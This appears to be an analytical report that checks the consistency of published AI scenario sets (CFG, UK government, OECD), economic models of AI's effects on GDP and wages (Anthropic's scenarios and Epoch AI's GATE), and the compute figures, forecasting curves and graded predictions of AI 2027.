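CFG's *The future of AI*, published in 2025, contains five stories with two endings each. CFG explains its method separately. It began with a long list of parameters and cut it to nine, keeping those that were relevant to decisions and as causally independent as possible. CFG left out job losses and the number of AI users because it considered them consequences of other parameters.

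Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question, and most have a definite threshold. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can at least triple its speed, and a multilateral safety agreement must bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. These definitions are much easier to check against events than a score from 1 to 5. Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

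CFG then published four rules for discarding combinations. Applied literally, the rules leave 210 of the 512. CFG ended up with ten scenarios, so unless it also used other rules, most of the remaining reduction came from its judgement about which futures were similar enough to group together. Expert comments and events later changed the stories.

One of the rules prevents an inconsistency by excluding futures that have a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no multilateral agreement. In CFG's list of parameters, a front-runner is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and the American lead is narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. An American front-runner would therefore contradict a narrow American lead. The rule doesn't apply when there is an agreement, presumably because an international consortium could be the front-runner,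 with American and Chinese developers close together behind it.

But a Chinese company could also be the front-runner. The best American developer would then be behind, which counts as less than a year ahead, so both statements would be true. The rule deletes this future too. CFG's only stated reason for the rule is that companies currently lead AI development, but the leader could still be a Chinese company.

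When CFG states the rule, it also describes the narrow lead as the United States being *at least* a year ahead. Under that definition, an American front-runner and a narrow American lead are compatible, so there is nothing to exclude. This is surely a slip, but anyone who programmed the rule from that sentence would delete 64 combinations for no reason.

The rule on open-weight models has a different purpose. It excludes futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. CFG says that these futures are not unlikely, and that it left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers and to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

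This rule seems to be printed the wrong way round. It lists open models together with *inadequate* guardrails, which is the combination CFG wanted to keep. Reversing it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because CFG defines guardrails in terms of closed models and biological design tools, and good guardrails on those don't stop people from misusing an open model. The finished stories are less strict than the rule. In one ending, The agent economy, slightly weaker open systems give people an alternative to the big American platforms without causing a wave of misuse, although it is unclear from the story whether those systems are large enough to count as powerful.

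Excluding a scenario because it is inconsistent should be valid for everyone who uses the set, because nobody needs to plan for an impossible future. Whether a scenario can be excluded as irrelevant depends on the question. For example, if a government uses the set to evaluate a ban on powerful open-weight models, and every scenario with such models also includes large-scale misuse, the ban will always look good. The set contains no future in which the ban has drawbacks without preventing large-scale misuse. Anyone studying that ban would have to put the excluded scenarios back.

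After writing its stories, CFG also added numbers to them, including the computing power of each year's largest training run. In the Plateau scenario, that computing power grows at most 2.5-fold a year, and its growth slows over time. But in the scenario's story, a company launches a training run in 2027 with five times the computing power used to train any public model. The growth rate and the story are consistent only if companies had already carried out training runs much larger than those behind public models, without releasing the results.

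### Could the three sets share a baseline?

The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to become a shared baseline across the British government. The health department has already adapted them, using only three of the five, assuming high AI capability, and partly redefining "global cooperation" as whether Britain builds or buys its AI. These changes may suit the health service, but another ministry could use the same scenario names to mean something different. Combining the British scenarios with the other two sets would be even harder than keeping their meaning consistent across ministries.

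| | British government | OECD | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | February 2026 | 2025 |
| Horizon | 2030, with notes on 2040 | Mid-2030 | 2029 to 2032, depending on the story |
| Measure of capability | Position in the plausible range for 2030 | Comparison with humans, and task lengths | Whether AI passes set thresholds |
| Adoption | Scored | Left out | In the stories, but not a parameter |
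| Government policy | British policy left out | One possible cause of any trajectory | Part of the parameters and the stories |

The British and OECD capability scales are easy to confuse. A score of 3 in the British set means AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. On the OECD's scale, late-2024 AI scored 3 for language. Comparing the scores directly would treat two very different levels of AI as equal.

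Policies written into a scenario cause more trouble, because planners use scenarios to test policies. In The agent economy, the United States bans the open release of the largest models and the European Union requires publicly funded ones to be open. An official who used this scenario to test a European openness rule would be adding a policy it already contains. The British set mostly avoids this problem by leaving out British policy, but in Augmented Growth the Five Eyes countries, including Britain, have agreed on international safety standards.

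The capability paths would be the easiest part to merge because the slow, middle and fast British paths closely resemble the OECD's last three. Some of the wording is identical, including the statement that "AI-guided robots can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments". This overlap also makes the agreement between the British and OECD paths weak evidence that either set is right. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, advised on both the British update and CFG's set.

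A workable baseline set of scenarios would probably keep its assumptions separate, as climate researchers separate assumptions about society from climate policies. It could combine three capability paths from the OECD's method, starting from current AI, with three rates of adoption by firms and two assumptions about how many workers AI replaces. That makes 18 combinations, few enough to check one by one, including some in which very capable AI spreads slowly. Policies, including the treaties and bans in CFG's stories, could then be added to any combination.

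## How do economic models tie AI capability and adoption to growth and wages?

A finance ministry that has chosen a path for AI capability and a rate of adoption still needs a model to estimate their effects on output, wages and jobs. In such models, economists usually treat the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a house, and work out how the economy changes when AI does some of them more cheaply.

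### From tasks to output

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the United States up to the start of 2030. It comes from Anthropic, which sells the Claude AI models and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities, and describes AI in each mainly through five inputs.

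| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people actually use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first row counts tasks by the wages employers pay for them. All the affected tasks belong to "cognitive" occupations (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff), which employ 62% of American workers. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030.

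The first three inputs, together with labour's share of national income, give the rise in total factor productivity. For the substantial scenario:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share × tasks AI can do × share adopted × gain per task

3.2% ≈ 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45

The formula uses natural logarithms, so a 57% gain enters as 0.45. Daron Acemoglu's forecast, the lowest that Cunningham compared, uses essentially the same formula with smaller inputs.

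The formula doesn't include the share of work that AI does without a worker. If AI makes a contract review a third cheaper, the saving is the same whether it helped the lawyer or did the review alone. But automating the review requires more machines and shifts the whole wage for it to the machines' owners. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40% of income, so the extra capital adds roughly 5.5% to output, which is why GDP rises by 8.3%, more than twice the productivity gain.

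Capability and adoption multiply each other, so a low level of either can hold back growth. Anton Korinek said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even AI that can do amazing things has no economic effect if nobody uses it. If adoption in the extreme scenario is lowered to the modest scenario's 20%, with capability and gains unchanged, the formula gives a productivity gain only a third as large. A ministry could therefore use this model to study very capable AI that spreads slowly, the combination missing from the British government's scenarios.

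### Do the results add up?

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
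| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online tool based on the paper, shows US GDP in 2030 as $34.1, $36.3 and $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices in the three scenarios. Dividing these figures by 1.016, 1.083 and 1.324 respectively gives about $33.5 trillion each time, so all three scenarios use the same baseline.

The split between workers and owners of capital is also consistent. In the extreme scenario, workers get 45.2% of an economy that is 32.4% larger. That equals 59.8% of what GDP would have been without AI, slightly less than the 60% they would have received. The paper reports a 0.5% rise in labour income, which matches wages times employment and differs from this calculation by less than 1%. Owners of capital get the other 54.8%, which equals 72.6% of GDP without AI. They would have received 40%, so their income rises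 by 81%.

The tool says that an economy growing at 15% a year doubles every 4.5 years, which looks wrong at first. At 15.4% compounded once a year, doubling takes 4.8 years. But the paper measures growth as a change in logarithms, which is equivalent to continuous compounding:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.154 = 4.5 years

Measured the usual way, GDP grows by 16.6% in the last year of the scenario, so using the 15.4% figure as an annual rate slightly understates the growth. The scenario reaches this rate only at the end, and the model can't show whether it would last long enough for the economy to double.

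Some of the tool's descriptions are easier to misread than the numbers. In the paper's extreme scenario, AI could do 80% of knowledge work but does 48%, and it does nine-tenths of that 48% without a worker. The tool says that AI in this scenario is better than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks and does "nearly all of them autonomously", which a reader could take to mean that AI does nearly all knowledge work.

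The scenarios also differ in their estimates of the present. All three start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI can do 14% of the economy's work and people use it for a tenth of that work. But the productivity gain at that date is 35% in the modest scenario and 57% in the extreme one. This difference is defensible because field trial results vary, but better measurements could resolve it now.

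The baseline is a harder problem. Korinek and colleagues assume that without AI, productivity would keep growing at its postwar average of 1% a year, and they add AI's contribution on top. That average already includes the internet's contribution, and the tool compares AI's effect in the modest scenario to the internet's, so adding the two risks double counting, as in the forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Double counting would matter much less in the extreme scenario, where AI adds more than six percentage points to productivity growth.

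### Do compute and energy limit growth?

The model has one kind of capital, which covers chips, power stations and office buildings, so it doesn't represent compute or electricity separately. The only limit is how readily the supply of capital grows when its price rises. Korinek and colleagues assume the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rent it earns.

The extreme scenario requires 56.3% more capital in 2030 than the economy would have without AI. The capital stock without AI would be about 3.5 times GDP, or $117 trillion, so the scenario needs an extra $66 trillion, nearly all of it added in the three and a half years after mid-2026. Even if the economy were at its 2030 size for that whole period, it would produce only $155 trillion. The extra capital would take more than 40% of that output, on top of the quarter of GDP that ordinary investment needs in the model. Foreigners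 could finance some of it, but the extra investment would come to $19 trillion a year, about a sixth of world output. The substantial scenario needs about $4.6 trillion a year, or roughly an eighth of American GDP, and the modest one less than $0.8 trillion.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their setting implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They defend it by arguing that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. They also rerun the scenarios with other settings, and the table shows the extreme one.

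| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in its rent | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (the paper's choice) | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% |

Even the first row needs $39 trillion of extra capital. The extreme scenario's arithmetic is therefore consistent, but its causes are doubtful, because it combines very fast automation with an investment boom that the model doesn't explain. If companies could not build data centres and power stations that fast, output would be lower, and the average wage could easily fall instead of rising. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and the increase comes partly out of wages.

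### Who gains and who loses?

In the model, cognitive workers who lose their jobs to AI look for work elsewhere, mostly in occupations that AI doesn't affect. Those occupations gain because different kinds of work complement each other. If architects can design buildings faster and more cheaply, for example, builders have more to build. In the extreme scenario, output grows much faster than the number of builders, so their wages rise by a third.

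Moving between occupations takes time. Korinek and colleagues estimate that, in normal conditions, an unemployed worker's search for jobs in the other group of occupations is 17% as effective as a search within their own group. They lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, arguing that many displaced people would be competing for jobs that employers haven't yet created.

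How fast wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers are hurt mainly by lower pay or by unemployment. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust at once, cognitive workers' pay is 42% below its no-AI level and their unemployment rate is only 2.6%. If wages adjust very slowly, their pay is 3% above the no-AI level, but 24% are out of work. The main results (pay down 11.5%, unemployment 17.9%) assume that wages close half of the gap each year. According to the paper, there is no agreed value for this speed, so the model's forecasts of wages or unemployment alone are much less certain than its forecasts of their combined effect.

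The model can also estimate the cost of compensating the losers. In the extreme scenario, total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%. Without AI, these occupations would have earned 62% of labour income, which is 60% of GDP. The loss is therefore about 11.6% of GDP without AI, or about 9% of the larger GDP with AI. A transfer of that size would be unprecedented, but it would use less than half of the gains from AI.

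Several economists who reviewed the work pointed out that AI could raise the returns to capital and drive the wages of the two groups apart, and Anthropic added both effects to its model. Other objections remain open, including some reviewers' doubts that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress.

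That last objection is serious. Research spending in the model is a share of GDP, so when AI makes GDP 32% larger, research gets 32% more money. But ideas get harder to find, and the results of research build up over decades, so by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. According to the tool, the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI. The model doesn't include a process for self-improvement, and Korinek and colleagues say they put its effects directly into the gain per task. A reader can't tell from the model whether self-improvement would produce a gain of 123% by 2030, ten times that, or much less.

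### GATE: computing AI's progress inside the model

The research group Epoch AI built an integrated assessment model of the world economy, described in *GATE* (2025). In it, investment pays for better AI, AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model has three linked parts.

The first turns money into effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Research makes both hardware and software more efficient, following the same kind of equation:

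growth of efficiency = θ × (efficiency)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace, and φ makes further gains harder as efficiency rises. For software, λ is 0.14, so doubling research spending makes efficiency grow only about 10% faster. Software improvements help every existing chip, while hardware improvements help only new ones.

The second part calculates how much automation a given amount of effective compute allows. More compute automates nothing new until it passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase automates an equal share of all tasks, until AI can do everything. For example, if AI can do 10% of tasks at the threshold and full automation needs 10,000 times as much compute, each tenfold increase automates another 22.5% of tasks. AI can also do somewhat harder tasks if it uses more compute on each one, so a planner can trade off training a larger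 model against running a smaller one for longer.

The third part is a production function. With the default settings:

output = A × (effective labour)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

A is a constant. Effective labour combines the work done on every task by people and by "digital workers", meaning AI systems that do as much of a task as one person would:

effective labour = [average over all tasks of (people + digital workers)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

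The default for ρ is −0.65, and a negative value means that tasks complement each other, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and digital workers cost nothing. If all the displaced people move to the other half, effective labour rises at most 5.8-fold, and with the same capital, output about triples. If nobody can change jobs, effective labour rises only 2.9-fold and output doubles. Once AI can do every task, this limit disappears, and the economy can produce more labour by building more chips.

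An imaginary decision-maker, called a "social planner", chooses how much the world invests in chips, research and other capital, and how to divide compute between training AI and running it. The planner's goal is to maximise people's consumption over time. Users set everything else, including how much compute full automation requires.

The GATE paper gives two different values for some of its defaults. The maximum efficiency of software is 10,000 times today's in a table and 100,000 times in the text, and initial spending on software research is $5 billion in one place and $10 billion in another. Only $5 billion reproduces the paper's value for θ, so the model presumably uses that figure. Anyone rebuilding GATE from the paper would have to check such values against the online version.

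### What GATE leaves out

The paper discusses its weaknesses at length. The planner counts all the benefits of research to society, but real companies capture only some of them and would invest less. The paper acknowledges that this could bias the results substantially upwards, and includes an optional setting that makes the planner value research less. Another option makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate everything, which generally delays investment.

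Other omissions tend to make GATE's projections too fast. It doesn't model the supply of training data, and by default it assumes that displaced workers move freely to other tasks. But GATE also leaves out technological progress outside chips and AI software, so AI can't speed up research in medicine or materials, which tends to make the projections too slow. According to the paper, adding this effect would often make growth run away to infinity, which the model can't handle. The total bias could therefore go either way.

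GATE limits how fast the world can build chips by making each chip more expensive as building speeds up. With the default exponent of 4, and assuming a time constant of one year, adding chips at a rate that would double the world's stock in a year costs 3.75 times as much per chip as adding them slowly. GATE also assumes that chips lose 30% of their capacity a year through wear and obsolescence, while Korinek and colleagues use 5% for all capital. If much of the new capital in their model were chips, a smaller stock could earn the same income, but companies would have to replace nearly a third of it every year.

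Energy hardly restricts GATE's results. The only explicit energy limit is a cap on the heat that computers give off, set at 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, or about 450 times the electricity the world used in 2024. The paper names power supply and advanced chip manufacturing as constraints that a later version should model explicitly.

### Inputs set by hand and inputs the model determines

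| | Korinek and colleagues | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Set for 2030 | Computed from compute |
| Adoption | Set for 2030 | The planner uses AI wherever it pays |
| Investment in compute | Not separate from other capital | Computed |
| Technological progress outside AI | Postwar trend, slightly faster with AI | None |
| Physical tasks | AI doesn't affect them | AI automates them like any other task |
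| Wages and unemployment | Computed | Left out |

Setting inputs by hand makes disagreements easy to locate. If two economists get different results from Anthropic's model, they can compare the few inputs they chose, and surveys will eventually show whose were closer. But a user can set capability to its maximum without accounting for the cost of training AI to reach that level.

GATE prevents that inconsistency because AI can't improve until someone has paid for the compute. But it creates another by leaving out the adoption delays caused by legal worries, old software and reluctant staff, so it can't be used to study capable AI that spreads slowly. Raising the compute needed for automation would slow growth by making AI less capable, not by delaying its adoption. GATE also calculates the year in which AI can do half of all tasks, but the answer depends heavily on the user's guess about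 how much compute full automation needs.

A researcher could combine the two models by adjusting GATE's capability path to cover only cognitive tasks and using it as an input to Anthropic's model, with a separate assumption about adoption. They could also use GATE's investment path to check whether the capital in the extreme scenario could exist by 2030.

### Is it inconsistent to expect much better AI and 2.5% growth?

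*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, reports a median growth forecast of 2.5% a year, only half a point above the usual medium-run baseline. Yet the median respondent in each of its five groups expects substantial advances in AI by 2030, and expects labour force participation to fall only about as much as an ageing population would explain. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the sample was 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy (treated as two groups), 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

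Under Anthropic's model, these beliefs seem to conflict. Half a point of extra growth for four years makes GDP about 2% larger, which is close to the modest scenario. In the substantial scenario, 40% adoption makes GDP 8.3% larger. If AI becomes that capable and the effect shrinks in proportion to adoption, a 2% gain implies adoption of about 10% in 2030, the same as in mid-2026. People would use AI for about twice as much work as today because it could do twice as many tasks, but they would use it for the same share of what it could do. If growth without AI would be 1.7% rather than 2.0%, the implied adoption is about 15%, which is easier to believe.

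A forecaster could still hold both beliefs for good reasons. Companies often take many years to reorganise around a new technology. The tasks that AI can't do may hold back output, as they do in GATE. GDP largely excludes some of the benefits, such as help with household chores and hobbies. A forecaster may also think that AI does well on short, well-defined test tasks but saves little time in most real jobs.

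The way people combine possibilities matters too. The study also asked for conditional forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. For any one person, these should combine into an overall forecast:

expected growth = Σ (probability of each scenario × growth in that scenario)

If someone expects 5% growth with rapid AI progress and 2.2% without it, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, their average forecast is 2.8%. But someone who reports a typical future rather than an average would say 2.2%, the more likely outcome. The median forecast could therefore be 2.5% even if respondents see a substantial chance of much faster growth. The median forecasts for AI progress and growth may also come from different people.

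The study found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* explains that two economists can give rapid progress the same probability and still expect very different growth from it, depending on how fast they think AI will spread and whether they think new jobs will replace lost ones. Both forecasts may be internally consistent.

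Anthropic's survey offers a partial test. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, how much it would do on its own and how long displaced workers would need to find jobs. Korinek and colleagues then calculated what the answers would mean for the economy, using the 3,259 people who answered every question. In the median result, the economy grows 5.3% a year in 2030 and GDP is 8.6% higher than it would be without AI. That growth rate is twice what the public predicted when asked directly in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ended in February 2026.

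The respondents were different people, and AI improved between the two surveys, but much of the gap may come from how Anthropic asked about capability. Its survey listed eight tasks, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and the typical respondent expected AI to manage six of them by 2030. Korinek and colleagues converted this into 71% of all knowledge work. But when cognitive workers were asked how much of their own working time would go to tasks AI could do as well as they could, the median answer was 27%. If we use 27% instead of 71%, and again assume that the effect shrinks in proportion, GDP would be only about 3% higher in 2030. That is less than one extra percentage point of growth a year, and not far from the 2.5% forecast.

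## How well do the story and the numbers of AI 2027 fit together?

Unlike the economic models in the last section, which leave the storyline to the user, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single storyline. It runs in dated steps to October 2027, then splits into two endings that both continue past the end of that year. The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company whose AI systems, Agent-0 to Agent-4, take over programming and then AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, which published the story along with five supplements.

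AI 2027 gives so many dates that it has to include figures a less specific story could leave out. Readers can therefore check the story against its own supplements and, twenty months later, against events.

### What each supplement did

Many readers assumed that the supplements came first and the story followed from them. In an online discussion, Kokotajlo has since described how he and his co-author Eli Lifland remember the work.

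| Supplement | Question | Role in writing the story |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | When will AI automate programming? | A crude early version helped set the date; the later model was mostly a check |
| Takeoff | How fast will AI improve after that? | Suggested the milestones and how much AI speeds up research; otherwise mostly a check |
| Compute | How many chips will there be, and who will use them? | The figures went straight into the story |
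| AI goals | What will the AI systems want? | Early versions decided this part of the plot |
| Security | Could someone steal the AI? | Confirmed that the theft in the story was likely, and shaped the cyberattacks |

The team worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months and edited both as their views changed. They don't remember how much an early takeoff model changed the speed of events. Another participant in the discussion said that the models hadn't generated the story in any meaningful sense. Kokotajlo called this false, but he also said that only the compute figures went directly from a model into the text.

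### Why the story kept 2027

Kokotajlo first chose 2027 because it was his median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year, but decided this would take a lot of work and hardly change the implications. They noted the new median in a footnote.

By then 2027 was his mode, the single most likely year. A mode can easily fall before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecaster might give 2025 a 5% chance, 2026 12%, 2027 20% and 2028 15%, and spread the other 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 37%, and the median is 2028.

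So the date didn't contradict the forecast, and a scenario may follow any possible path. But AI 2027 calls its story the authors' best guess, and a reader who takes that to mean "more likely than not by 2027" will attribute to them a forecast they didn't hold. In November 2025 they added a note to the top of the page to prevent this misunderstanding.

### Chips, operations and watts

Two equations tie together the physical quantities in a story like this one:

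training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

power = chips × watts per chip × facility overhead

An operation is one addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Facility overhead covers cooling and electrical losses.

A million chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would do about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. They would need about 1.7 GW if each chip, with its share of the server, draws 1.4 kW and the overhead factor is 1.2.

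Both equations include the number of chips, so the size and length of a training run nearly determine its electricity use. The 1.7 GW for this run is almost twice the 946-megawatt (MW) capacity of the largest single data centre that Epoch AI had recorded by mid-2026. A story containing this run would therefore need a second site, more efficient chips or more time.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), the compute supplement, rates an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the same chip by its 8-bit operations, of which it does nearly twice as many a second. Multiplying Dean's chip counts by Epoch's speed would therefore nearly double the calculated size of every training run.

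### Does the compute supplement add up?

Dean lists the world's stock of AI chips during each of OpenBrain's training runs, OpenBrain's share of that stock, and the fraction of that share used for training. Multiplying the three gives the number of chips used in each run. The table converts this number into operations, assuming 30% utilisation and counting the first and last months in full.

| Model | Chips in the run (H100-equivalents) | Months | Calculated operations | Dean's figure |
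|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | 240,000 | 8 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | 650,000 | 8 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | 1.9 million | 12 | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 (added to Agent-2) | 2.3 million | 6 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-4 (added to Agent-3) | 2.9 million | 5 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10²⁸ |

Four of the five runs agree after rounding, and Agent-0 is off by a factor of up to 1.5. However, the supplement uses 30% utilisation for the company's yearly compute budget and 40% in a chart of the same company's growth. Using 40% throughout would make every run a third larger.

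The power figures are closely consistent with the assumptions behind them. Dean assumes that chips last about four years, so the stock at the end of 2027 consists of chips made from 2024 onwards. Adding up each year's production gives 101 million H100-equivalents, compared with Dean's 100 million. Multiplying each year's chips by that year's power per chip gives 64 GW, compared with Dean's 62 GW. OpenBrain's share is about 10 GW.

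In the AI 2027 supplement, OpenBrain has 18% of a world stock of 80 million chips, which would draw about 10 GW at 700 watts per chip. A critic on the davefriedman blog used the same wattage but calculated 70 GW because he had given the company all 100 million chips. That figure would have been a serious objection, but a reader pointed out the mistake.

Dean's figure of 50 GW for AI in the United States is harder to judge. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts 66 GW for all American data centres in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. If both are right, 16 GW is left for everything other than AI. This is possible, but it leaves conventional computing little or no room to grow. Goldman Sachs also expects only 50% to 60% of scheduled capacity to open on time.

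The spending figures are less consistent. One table has the leading company spending $12.5 billion on compute in 2025, $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion over the four quarters of 2027. Another table gives $16 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion for the same company. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but a modeller who took 2026 from the first table and 2027 from the second would get growth of 3.3 times instead of the second table's 2.5.

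A more important weakness is that some of the numbers used in the story were partly based on it. Dean says that the estimates of chip production and ownership are largely independent of the story, while those for how OpenBrain uses its chips depend heavily on it. Even the production figures depend on it slightly. They put average chip performance in 2027 at 2.4 times the H100's, instead of the 2.2 times implied by past trends, partly because AI helps to design the chips in the story. Agreement between the story and these figures shows that the team was careful, but it doesn't make either more likely to be right.

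The supplement's labels blur this distinction. The section on research automation, in which AI speeds up progress 2,000-fold by the end of 2027, is labeled an "informed forecast based on public information". Later users need to know which parts they can borrow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for another AI scenario, adopts the supplement and states that it doesn't presuppose the team's other predictions. This is true of the chip production figures but not of the whole document. Europe 2031 also assumes slower growth in chips than the original, because of bottlenecks in chipmaking machines.

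### A curve that reaches infinity

The timelines supplement drew the most detailed criticism, from a computational physicist writing as titotal. The supplement forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", which titotal summarises as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. The forecasters preferred their other method, which starts from a benchmark and estimates the gaps that remain after AI has mastered it.

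The first method gives about 40% probability to steady exponential growth and another 40% to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After n doublings, the time elapsed on the faster curve is

t = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

where T is the first doubling time (4.5 months in the central case) and α is the shrinkage (0.1). Like the OECD's fastest trajectory, this curve reaches infinite task lengths after a fixed time. Here that time is T/α, or 45 months, which ends around the close of 2028, whatever AI could do at the start.

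The two forecasters set different thresholds for the length of task a superhuman coder must be able to handle. Lifland chose ten years and his colleague chose six weeks. The next table shows how long AI would take to reach each threshold starting from 15-minute tasks, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out any help AI gives to research.

| Shrinkage per doubling (α) | Months to six-week tasks | Months to ten-year tasks |
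|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 |

One of the forecasters' thresholds is eighty times the other. This difference shifts the forecast by more than two years if growth is exponential, but by eight months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The choice of this shrinkage rate, α, affects the forecast more than almost anything AI can do today, yet the original simulation fixed it at 10% in every run on the faster curve. It also fixed the starting task length, although METR's estimate has wide error bars.

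A reader whom titotal cites changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The supplement defended the faster curve partly by arguing that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and that task lengths had recently doubled every 3.5 months, twice as fast as the longer trend. In titotal's view, the first argument is undeveloped, and a recent speedup fits many curves, including a one-time jump to a faster exponential. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms. He agreed to remove one argument that, if valid, pointed towards slower growth, and his updated model of June 2025 let α vary. He still disagreed with titotal about method more broadly.

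In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) admit another mistake: they had shared a graph with a curve that did not come from the model. Measured task lengths had grown at 66% of the pace of that curve, but at 104% of the pace of a central run of the actual model.

The second figure is a success for the model, but it is weak evidence about the disputed shape of the curve. After ten months, exponential growth with a 4.5-month doubling time multiplies task length by 4.7, and the faster curve multiplies it by 5.2, a difference too small for any measurement of this kind to detect. After twenty months the factors are 22 and 48, which should be distinguishable. Unfortunately, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

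### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the team replaced its timelines and takeoff models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese commentary by 一色, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for an AI that automates coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. It attributes much of the delay to limits on electricity, data centre construction and chip supply, which the old model had largely left out, with its emphasis on AI improving its own software.

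The new model, like the old one, did not settle the team's views. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported the new forecast as AGI between 2029 and 2032. These dates can all be right because they refer to different milestones and mix a model's output with people's judgement. But a planner who copied one without its definition could easily be off by several years.

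### How the scenario compares with events

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025 by calculating how fast each quantity had moved relative to the story. Overall, they found that progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and new data had raised this estimate to about 75% by July 2026. The result depends on how they average the predictions, as the median for individual predictions is 84%. They were grading their own work, although they published every prediction and its outcome.

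| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue at a yearly rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's computing power, end of 2025 | About 1.4 GW (9% of Dean's world total) | 1.9 GW (OpenAI) |

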